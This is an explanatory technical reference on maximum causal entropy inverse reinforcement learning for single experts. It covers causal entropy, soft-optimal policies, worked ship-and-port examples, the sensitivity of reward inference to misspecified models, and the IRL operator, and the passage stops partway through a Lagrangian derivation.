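# Inverse reinforcement learning with maximum causal entropy, for one agent and for several

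## Decisions, rewards and the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent, called the expert in the literature, may be a person, an animal or a program. The answer is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation so that the expert's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

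The many versions of IRL differ mainly in what they assume about the expert. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the maximum causal entropy version the most popular. It assumes that the expert favours high reward but acts with some randomness. Researchers first developed it for a single expert and later extended it to several experts who affect one another.

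### A model of one agent's choices

Both directions of the problem use the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a distribution η that gives the probability of starting in each state. At every time step the agent sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) illustrates the model with ships heading for a port. The states are positions on a 100 by 100 grid and the actions are the four compass directions. Entering the port earns a large reward and every other move incurs a small penalty, so a captain does best by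 taking the shortest route to the port.

A policy π gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$. To rank policies we need one number for each, and since the process may never end, a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, deals with this: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The expected discounted reward of a policy is then

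$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The short form on the left is the notation of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). It stands for the expected discounted sum of rewards over all steps, though it is easy to misread as the average reward of a single step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value of this sum.

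One more object does a great deal of work later. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The entries of $\rho_\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, not to 1, so it is a frequency only in a loose sense. It is useful because it lets us write the expected discounted reward as a weighted sum, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. This sum is linear in the reward, and $\rho_\pi$ accounts for all the effects of discounting and randomness.

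A two-state version of Heim's ocean illustrates this, with numbers chosen for this reference. A ship starts at sea. If the captain steers, the ship reaches port at the next step and stays there; if the captain drifts, it remains at sea. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the captain steers with probability 0.6. The ship is still at sea after $t$ steps with probability $0.4^t$, so its discounted time at sea is $\sum_t (0.5 \times 0.4)^t = 1.25$, of which 0.75 is spent steering and 0.5 drifting. The discounted time in both states must total $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$, which leaves 0.75 for the port.

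| State and action | Reward | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| At sea, steer | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| At sea, drift | 0 | 0.50 |
| In port, stay | 1 | 0.75 |

Multiplying across and adding gives an expected discounted reward of 0.6. A captain who always steers gets the optimal reward, −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.

We can also recover the policy from the occupancies in the table. Dividing 0.75 by 1.25 gives 0.6, the probability of steering. Ho and Ermon use the general result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Strictly, the occupancy measure fixes the policy only in states the agent reaches, because in other states the ratio is 0/0. An occupancy measure is valid if its entries are non-negative and the flow balances, meaning that the discounted time in a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions.

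### From reward to policy, and from policy to reward

The ordinary problem is to find an optimal policy for a complete MDP, reward included. The inverse problem is to find the reward, given the rest of the MDP and the expert's policy $\pi_E$. In practice, the observer doesn't know $\pi_E$ and estimates whatever the method needs from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

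Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons for solving the inverse problem. The first is scientific, to find out which reward a natural system is optimising. The second is apprenticeship, learning a skill from somebody who has it. Inferring a reward may seem unnecessary for the second purpose, since the apprentice could simply copy the behaviour. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that replicate the behaviour directly and methods that learn the objective behind it.

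Direct copying, or behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled examples and fits a function from states to actions. This can work well. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a 1988 system that drove across North America using a neural network with one hidden layer of five units to map camera images to steering. But a small error puts the learner in a state that the expert never visited, where the fitted function has little data to guide it, so the next error tends to be larger. Ho and Ermon note that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, whereas learning a reward avoids this build-up of errors because the reward ranks whole trajectories.

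Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving to argue for rewards. Repeating an expert's exact trajectory is useless there because the traffic is different every time, but the trade-off between considerations such as speed, following distance and lane changes carries over from one drive to the next. Although they knew how to drive, they did not believe they could write that trade-off down as a specific reward function, and they report that engineers usually adjust rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right. This makes it attractive to learn the reward from a demonstration. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a view they attribute to reinforcement learning as a field. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse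 Reinforcement Learning*, add that a reward makes behaviour easier to interpret because it gives explicit information about why the expert chose as they did.

Ho and Ermon doubt that inferring a reward first is always worthwhile. Many IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every step of the search for a reward, which takes a lot of computation, and researchers then often judge the result by the quality of the actions it leads to. Their case for learning a policy directly seems right when good actions are the only goal. The argument for inferring a reward is strongest when the environment is going to change, or when the aim is to learn the reward itself.

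### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

The inverse problem as stated has a trivial solution. If $r(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action, every policy has expected discounted reward 0, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore explains a champion's behaviour and a beginner's equally well. Because it is a formally valid solution, mathematicians would call the problem ill-posed. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, which changes only a little when the data change a little.

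Throwing out the zero reward does not help much. Consider a captain who always steers, and ask which rewards make this optimal. Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition in terms of advantage, meaning the gain from taking some action once and then following the expert's policy, compared with following the expert's policy throughout. A reward explains the expert exactly when the advantage is zero for every action the expert takes and at most zero for every other action. With γ = 0.5, steering at once is worth $r_{\text{steer}} + r_{\text{port}}$. Drifting once and then steering is worth $r_{\text{drift}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{steer}} + r_{\text{port}})$. So the condition comes down to

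$$r_{\text{steer}} + r_{\text{port}} \ge 2\,r_{\text{drift}},$$

and half of all possible rewards satisfy it. The reward in the table does. So does a reward of 1.5 for steering, 0 for drifting and −1 for each step in port, which describes a captain who dislikes the port and enjoys the wheel.

These two captains behave identically, so no number of recordings will distinguish them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, stress that infinitely many rewards remain possible however many demonstrations the observer collects, because even exact knowledge of $\pi_E$ doesn't rule them out. The difference between the captains' rewards matters when the environment changes. If both captains are given a way to leave port, at a reward of 0, the first stays and the second puts out to sea again. Gleave and Toyer make the general point that some differences between rewards, such as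 a change of scale, never affect the optimal policy, but others do affect it in states that the demonstrations never reached. The second kind is a problem because transfer to new conditions was a main reason for wanting a reward.

To choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that pick one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Metelli and colleagues instead estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set. Other researchers use more evidence, such as demonstrations in several environments or direct feedback from people. Maximum causal entropy IRL changes the assumption that the expert is optimal, and a very small example shows why one might want to do this.

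### An expert who takes the first action 80% of the time

Suppose there is one state and two actions, so the expert faces the same choice at every step. The expert takes the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%. What are the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$?

Most people would guess that the expert likes the first action better. The classical model does not allow that. A policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ has expected discounted reward

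$$\frac{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2}{1-\gamma} = \frac{r_2 + p\,(r_1 - r_2)}{1-\gamma},$$

which is a straight line in $p$. If $r_1$ is larger, the line rises and the only optimum is $p = 1$. If $r_2$ is larger, the only optimum is $p = 0$. An expert at $p = 0.8$ can be optimal only if the line is flat, that is, if $r_1 = r_2$. An exact maximiser mixes only between equally good actions.

The model therefore ignores how often the expert takes each action, which is the most informative part of the data. Splits of 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80 between the two actions all imply that the rewards are equal. Similarly, in Metelli and colleagues' analysis of the feasible reward set, it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action, not how probable that action is. With real recordings, this means that a single mistake can change the result. An expert who always takes the first action is compatible with any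 rewards for which $r_1 \ge r_2$, but if the same expert slips once in ten thousand choices, the model, taken literally, implies that the two rewards are exactly equal.

People make mistakes and vary in what they choose. The maximum causal entropy assumption allows for this by having the expert choose better actions with higher probability. An occasional poor choice then counts as a random mistake, and how often the expert chooses each action gives information about the rewards. Lazzati and colleagues point out that such assumptions are part of the problem and not a technical detail, because the same $\pi_E$ leads to different rewards under Ng and Russell's assumption and under the entropy assumption.

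### How the field got to several experts

Osa and colleagues trace the idea to Kalman's work on inverse optimal control in 1964, and the name inverse reinforcement learning to Russell in 1998. In 2000, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They identified the key difficulty, that many rewards fit the same policy, and formulated their heuristic for choosing among them as a linear program. Abbeel and Ng then showed how to perform nearly as well as the expert without resolving this ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where φ might record whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within ε of the expert's, the learner's value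 lies within ε of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1. Their algorithm finds such a policy, but they note that it need not recover the true reward.

Matching features is also ambiguous, because many policies can have the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used noisy records of real driving, resolved this by choosing the most random distribution over decisions that still matches the features. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) adapted the idea to settings where outcomes are partly random. It used causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The paper also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, with five deliberately imperfect recordings of hovering. A method that tried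 to explain the recordings as exactly optimal did badly, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the recorded features. The entropy method matched the demonstrated performance by design. The paper also has a section on several agents who take turns.

Ho and Ermon found that inferring a reward under the single-expert objective and then optimising it gives a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. They used this result to build an imitation algorithm that never computes the reward as a separate step. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to $N$ experts acting at once in a shared environment, each with their own reward. Their objective multiplies the entropy term by a weight β, and they state as a corollary that it equals the single-expert objective when $N = 1$ and β = 1.

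Does the objective for several experts become the objective for one when $N = 1$ and $\beta = 1$? Which results for a single expert still hold when there are several?

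## Causal entropy and the policy that maximises reward plus entropy

The objectives for one expert and for several both add a causal entropy term to the reward. This term determines what kind of expert the method assumes, so we must define it exactly before comparing the two objectives.

### Entropy, one action at a time

The entropy of a random choice measures how hard the choice is to predict. If action $a$ has probability $p(a)$, the surprise at seeing it is $-\log p(a)$, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the action becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

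$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has entropy $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An 80/20 choice has entropy of about 0.50, and a certain outcome has entropy 0. With $n$ actions, the maximum entropy is $\log n$, which only the uniform distribution reaches.

An agent in an MDP makes one such choice at every step. Causal entropy adds up the surprises, with the usual discount:

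$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

We get the same number by multiplying the discounted time the agent spends in each state by the entropy of its action there, then adding over states. For the captain who steers for port with probability 0.6, each decision at sea has entropy 0.67 and the ship spends 1.25 discounted steps at sea, so $H(\pi)$ is about 0.84. The port adds nothing because only one action is available there. Gleave and Toyer explain that the discount keeps the entropy consistent with the discounted reward, and that without it the sum could be infinite.

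The entropy is called "causal" because it measures the randomness of each action given the current state, which the agent knows when it acts, and not given later states. In the ship example, the next position reveals the action, since a ship that is still at sea must have drifted. If we conditioned on the whole sequence of states, the captain's actions would therefore have no entropy, even though the captain in effect tossed a weighted coin. Ziebart and colleagues note that causal entropy is never smaller than this conditional entropy, because extra information about the future cannot increase uncertainty. They took the concept from work on communication channels with feedback. The journal version of their work, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), describes the general task as estimating an unknown process from its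 interactions with a known one. In IRL the policy is the unknown process and the transitions are the known one.

### The entropy of a whole trajectory

Another option is to measure the randomness of the entire trajectory, outcomes included. For a trajectory τ of $T$ steps without discounting, the probability is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$p(\tau) = \eta(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

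Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign and averaging then gives

$$H(\tau) = \underbrace{H(s_0)}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{transition entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

For a discounted problem, we multiply the terms of both sums by $\gamma^t$. The agent can't influence where it starts, but it does influence the transition entropy by choosing where to go. An agent that maximised $H(\tau)$ would therefore favour actions with uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy for this reason whenever outcomes are partly random.

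If transitions are deterministic, every transition probability along the trajectory is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the transition entropy is zero. The trajectory entropy and the causal entropy then differ only by the entropy of the initial state, which is the same for every policy, so the same policies maximise both.

### A risky choice

The earlier maximum entropy method, from 2008, gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Osa and colleagues point out that this formula holds only in deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, the usual adaptation multiplies by the transition probabilities:

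$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Moving the product inside the exponential turns it into an extra reward of $\sum_t \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$. Osa and colleagues call this bias one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. Gleave and Toyer explain that, under this formula, the agent can get the outcome it wants by accepting a "log cost".

An example with a single decision, using numbers invented for this report, shows how much this can matter. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its expected reward is −4.

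| Trajectory | Reward | Chance, given the action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | $e^{1} = 2.72$ |
| Risky, win | 5 | 0.1 | $0.1\,e^{5} = 14.84$ |
| Risky, lose | −5 | 0.9 | $0.9\,e^{-5} = 0.01$ |

The trajectory formula gives the two risky trajectories about 84.5% of the total weight, so it implies that the expert gambles most of the time. It also implies that an expert who gambles wins 99.96% of the time, although the true chance of winning is 10%. No policy can produce this distribution, because the agent can only choose its action and the outcome is left to chance.

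The causal model weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward, so the risky action has probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{1})$, or about 0.7%.

The formula gives the risky action a probability of 84.5% almost entirely because it treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could pick. A preference for uncertainty contributes little. If we keep the true odds but reward the agent for the entropy of the whole trajectory, the risky action gets a bonus of 0.33, the entropy of a 10/90 gamble, and its probability rises only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The bonus would matter more in a close decision. If both actions had the same expected reward, it would raise the risky action's probability from 50% to 58%.

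The literature often uses "maximum entropy", or "MaxEnt", for both models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use the name for the causal model, while the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses it for the exponential distribution over trajectories. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write the two as equal in an MDP with random transitions and discounting, but the two are equal only when transitions are deterministic.

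It also needs γ = 1. If we weight trajectories by the exponential of their discounted reward, we multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ but do not discount the entropy. The action at step $t$ is therefore as random as if the entropy weight were $\gamma^{-t}$. With γ = 0.9, that weight reaches 2.9 by step 10. Under discounted causal entropy, the weight stays the same at every step. A reader can tell which model a paper uses from its formulas, but not reliably from the model's name.

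### Why choose the most random distribution?

The maximum entropy principle goes back to Jaynes in 1957. Under this principle, when several distributions agree with what we know, we choose the one with the highest entropy. There is an argument for this choice based on forecasting.

A forecaster states a distribution $Q$ over actions and incurs the log loss, $-\log Q(a)$, when action $a$ occurs. An opponent chooses the true distribution $P$, subject only to the known facts. Suppose there are three actions and we know only that the first occurs half the time. The maximum entropy forecast is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and its average loss is 1.04 however the opponent divides the other half. If the forecaster instead states (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the opponent can put the remaining half on the third action, which raises the average loss to 1.50.

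*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) sketches why this works in general. For a given $P$, the best forecast is $Q = P$, and its average loss is the entropy of $P$. An opponent who has to move first will therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first, so a forecaster who moves first can guarantee the same loss by forecasting the maximum entropy distribution.

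Ziebart and colleagues extended the guarantee to sequences in which the forecaster predicts each action using only the states so far. The guarantee holds if we maximise causal entropy, but not if we maximise the joint or conditional entropy and then average over future states, which is another reason to prefer causal entropy.

The principle of maximum causal entropy leads to maximising reward plus entropy. An observer who knows how much reward the expert collects on average applies the principle by choosing the most random policy with that average. Any policy that maximises expected reward plus β times causal entropy is the most random policy with its expected reward, since a more random one with the same expected reward would have a higher sum. In IRL the observer has to infer the reward, but the policy has the same form.

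The guarantee protects a forecaster against the worst case. It does not show that experts randomise, and it depends on how we describe the alternatives. Mai and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with three routes to the same destination, all with equal reward. If the routes are separate, a probability of 1/3 for each seems right. If two of them share the same road until just before the end, most people would see two options and expect probabilities of 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the others. The entropy model still gives 1/3 to each, because it counts every trajectory separately.

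Economists call this problem the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds between two options depend only on those options, so adding a near-copy of one takes probability from everything else. Mai and colleagues use a generalised entropy, which in effect lets the entropy weight vary from state to state. If the weight is close to zero where the two routes split, the model gives the expected 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They report that their version recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard one on recorded taxi journeys and a simulated grid.

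### The soft-optimal policy

The expert in the standard model maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The entropy weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and randomness. It is easiest to solve this for a single decision first. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

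Define a candidate policy $p$ and its normalising constant $Z$ by

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a}\exp(Q(a)/\beta).$$

Then $Q(a) = \beta\log p(a) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to $p$, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical. So the maximum is $\beta\log Z$, and $\pi = p$ is the only policy that reaches it.

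This solves the puzzle of the expert who takes the first of two actions 80% of the time. The ordinary model required the two rewards to be equal, but here the odds of 4 to 1 imply that $r_1 - r_2 = \beta\log 4$, or about 1.39β, so the expert prefers the first action.

For a longer problem we work backwards. At the last step, the value of an action is just its reward, and the single-decision formula applies. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and we apply the same formula again. Repeating this gives

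$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

With a finite horizon, $Q$, $V$ and π also depend on the time step. The procedure is called soft value iteration. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum gives standard value iteration, which finds an optimal policy. The name "soft" fits because $V(s)$ is at least the largest $Q(s,a)$ and exceeds it by at most $\beta\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions.

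If the process never ends, there is no last step to start from, so we can begin with any guess for $V$ and apply the update repeatedly. Adding ε to every $Q$ in a state adds ε to $V$, and a higher $Q$ never lowers $V$. So if two guesses differ by at most ε, one update leaves them at most γε apart. All guesses therefore converge to the same values, which give a single policy. Gleave and Toyer credit the full proof to Haarnoja and colleagues, who adapted an earlier one by Fox and colleagues.

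In the ship example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.5. The port has one action worth 1 per step, so its value is 2, and steering is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. Drifting is worth half the value of being at sea, which gives the equation

$$V_{\text{sea}} = \log\left(e^{0.8} + e^{V_{\text{sea}}/2}\right).$$

Starting from 0, the updates give 1.17, 1.39, 1.44, 1.45 and 1.46, where they settle. The captain steers about 52% of the time. The expected reward is 0.55, below the optimum of 0.8, but the entropy adds 0.91.

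Each reward produces one policy, which is the main advantage over the ordinary model, where ties leave many policies optimal. Strictly, the objective determines the policy only in states the agent can reach, but the recursion also gives action probabilities in the others.

### Soft, greedy and Boltzmann-rational experts

Descriptions of the model can be misleading. For example, Hong and colleagues describe an expert who maximises reward while randomising as much as possible, which could mean two different things. The two readings differ for a single decision with rewards (1, 1, 0) and β = 1.

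A greedy policy takes only the best actions, so it can divide its choices between the first two in any way. The most random greedy policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which maximises reward first and uses entropy only to break the tie. The soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus entropy and is about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). Its expected reward is 0.16 lower, but its higher entropy brings its combined score to 1.86, compared with 1.69 for the most random greedy policy.

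A single choice of the third action therefore does not rule out these rewards under the soft model. The soft policy approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) as β shrinks, but never reaches it. At β = 0.1, it still takes the third action about once in 44,000 decisions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a further model, the Boltzmann-rational expert. This expert also chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, but its $Q$ is the ordinary optimal value, which assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, whereas the soft $Q$ includes the entropy of later actions. Hong and colleagues treat the two models as equivalent, which is true for a single decision but not for a sequence, as the ship example shows.

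| Entropy weight β | Soft-optimal captain steers | Boltzmann-rational captain steers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 51% |

As β grows, the Boltzmann-rational captain's choice approaches a fair coin toss. The soft-optimal captain's probability of drifting goes past 50% and reaches 61.8% in the limit. The sea offers two actions and the port only one, so staying at sea keeps open the chance to randomise again. The soft-optimal policy therefore favours states with many acceptable options, which makes it different from an optimal policy with noise added. This also explains the result for the overlapping routes. The fork near the end adds $\beta\log 2$ to the value of the shared road. A Boltzmann-rational driver ignores that bonus and chooses the routes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as Mai and colleagues thought a person should.

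### Do real experts behave this way?

The first argument for the model is that it allows the expert to make mistakes. Gleave and Toyer point out that it gives every set of demonstrations a positive probability, even when only a trivial reward would make them all optimal. The model also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. If one action's soft value is $c$ below another's, the expert takes it $\exp(-c/\beta)$ times as often, which is a reasonable first description of how competent people make mistakes.

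Skalse and Abate also argue that the entropy term encourages something like caution. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster journey with several changes. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who could miss a connection would sensibly take the direct one. The entropy term has roughly this effect, since a route that requires exactly the right action at each change leaves little room to randomise. The argument is limited, though, because the term measures how many acceptable actions there are and has no direct connection with safety, as the drifting captain shows.

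The main objection to the soft-optimal model is that people's errors are often systematic. The model assumes that, given the state, the expert's next action is independent of past actions. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With a known reward that favours short walks, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. IRL infers the reward from behaviour, so an observer using the model would instead conclude that the person prefers route A, even if taking it was only a habit.

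Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They knew the reward and asked each model to predict a player's next action. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchen layouts. Their alternative model assumes that a person chooses a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it. By updating on a player's actions during an episode of under three minutes, it predicted almost as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people. The experiment did not try to infer rewards, but they argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour under a known reward is unlikely to recover the right reward from behaviour.

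In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested reward inference on simulated experts with various biases. Wrongly assuming that a biased expert was Boltzmann-rational harmed the inference far more than the bias itself did when the observer knew about it. One expert planned at most four steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. An observer who assumed normal foresight concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

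No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a good deal depends on how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues have a bad result and a good one. The bad result is for continuous actions: for any set of recordings, there is a true expert who differs very slightly from the assumed model but whose reward is far from the inferred one. They build this expert by altering its behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. The good result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ. Then

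$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\times\text{(average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ the truth and $c$ the strength of the concavity. Roughly, the condition means that an action which loses appeal as a parameter rises cannot regain it later. It fails in some simple navigation problems. Still, in their tests on grids and on the game Lunar Lander, including one with a bias estimated from real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

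In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate state that human behaviour is far more complex than any of the common models of it, including causal entropy. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be very close and still rank actions in opposite orders, as (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) do. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how differently two rewards rank policies.

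Skalse and Abate prove that the causal entropy model recovers the correct ranking of policies under only one kind of error, a wrong value of β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, because behaviour depends on the ratio of reward to β. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. They were surprised by the result for the discount factor, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. They also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can cause large errors, but that proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they admit may be rare.

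These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues apply their bound to experts with a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about transitions, which are the errors that concern Skalse and Abate. But Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate do not, and their result depends on the remaining ambiguity, because differences between rewards that have no effect on behaviour under one discount factor can have a large effect under another. In most applications several rewards do fit, so the pessimistic result is the safer guide to what the expert values. However, it is a worst-case result and does not show how large the error will usually be.

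Researchers still use the simple model widely, while looking for ways to repair it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps Boltzmann rationality as the model of people comparing pairs of answers from a language model. It proposes a lower rationality parameter λ = 1/β for comparisons in which cognitive biases are likely, so that those judgements count for less. *More Than Irrational* (2025) changes the model and treats apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, so an observer can infer the limits of a person's memory from their actions. The method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and its authors doubt that their memory model is rich enough for realistic agents.

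## Inferring the reward of a single expert

Soft value iteration computes a policy from a reward. To infer a reward from the expert's behaviour, we score candidate rewards by how well they explain that behaviour and look for the one with the best score.

### The IRL operator

The IRL operator takes the expert's policy and returns the set of rewards with the best score. Song and colleagues write it in terms of rewards as

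$$\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\max_{r}\; -\psi(r) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] - \max_{\pi}\big(H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]$ is the expected discounted reward that the expert would collect if $r$ were the true reward. The inner maximum is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve under $r$, and the soft-optimal policy achieves it. The reward regulariser ψ is a convex function that penalises some rewards, or rules them out by taking an infinite value. We can set ψ to zero for now.

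The expression compares the expert with the best entropy-regularised competitor, but includes an entropy term only for the competitor. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) explains that the expert's entropy $H(\pi_E)$ doesn't depend on $r$, so leaving it out doesn't change which reward is chosen. With $H(\pi_E)$ included, the expression becomes the expert's total of reward and entropy minus the best possible total. This difference is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for $r$.

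For the expert who chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time, we treat the choice as a single decision and fix $r_2 = 0$, so only $r_1$ is unknown.

| Candidate $r_1$ | Expert's reward | Best total of reward and entropy | Score (ψ = 0) | Gap with expert's entropy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 1.386 | 1.11 | 1.61 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.01 | −1.01 | −0.51 |

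A reward of 5 scores badly because an expert with that reward would choose the first action more than 99% of the time. The zero reward, which explained every expert in the classical problem, now explains only an expert who chooses uniformly at random.

Song and colleagues describe the idea as choosing a reward that creates a margin between the expert and every other policy. "Margin" is slightly misleading, since the expert can do no better than tie with the best competing policy.

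### From matching features to a reward

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same objective from a different starting point, which did not mention the expert's reward at all. Suppose we know a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and the expert's expected discounted total of each one, $\mu(\pi_E)$. Of all the policies with these totals, the maximum causal entropy principle picks the most random:

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi) = \mu(\pi_E).$$

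The standard way to handle such a constraint is to replace it with a price. We introduce one number $\theta_i$ for each feature, called a Lagrange multiplier, and form the Lagrangian

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\big).$$

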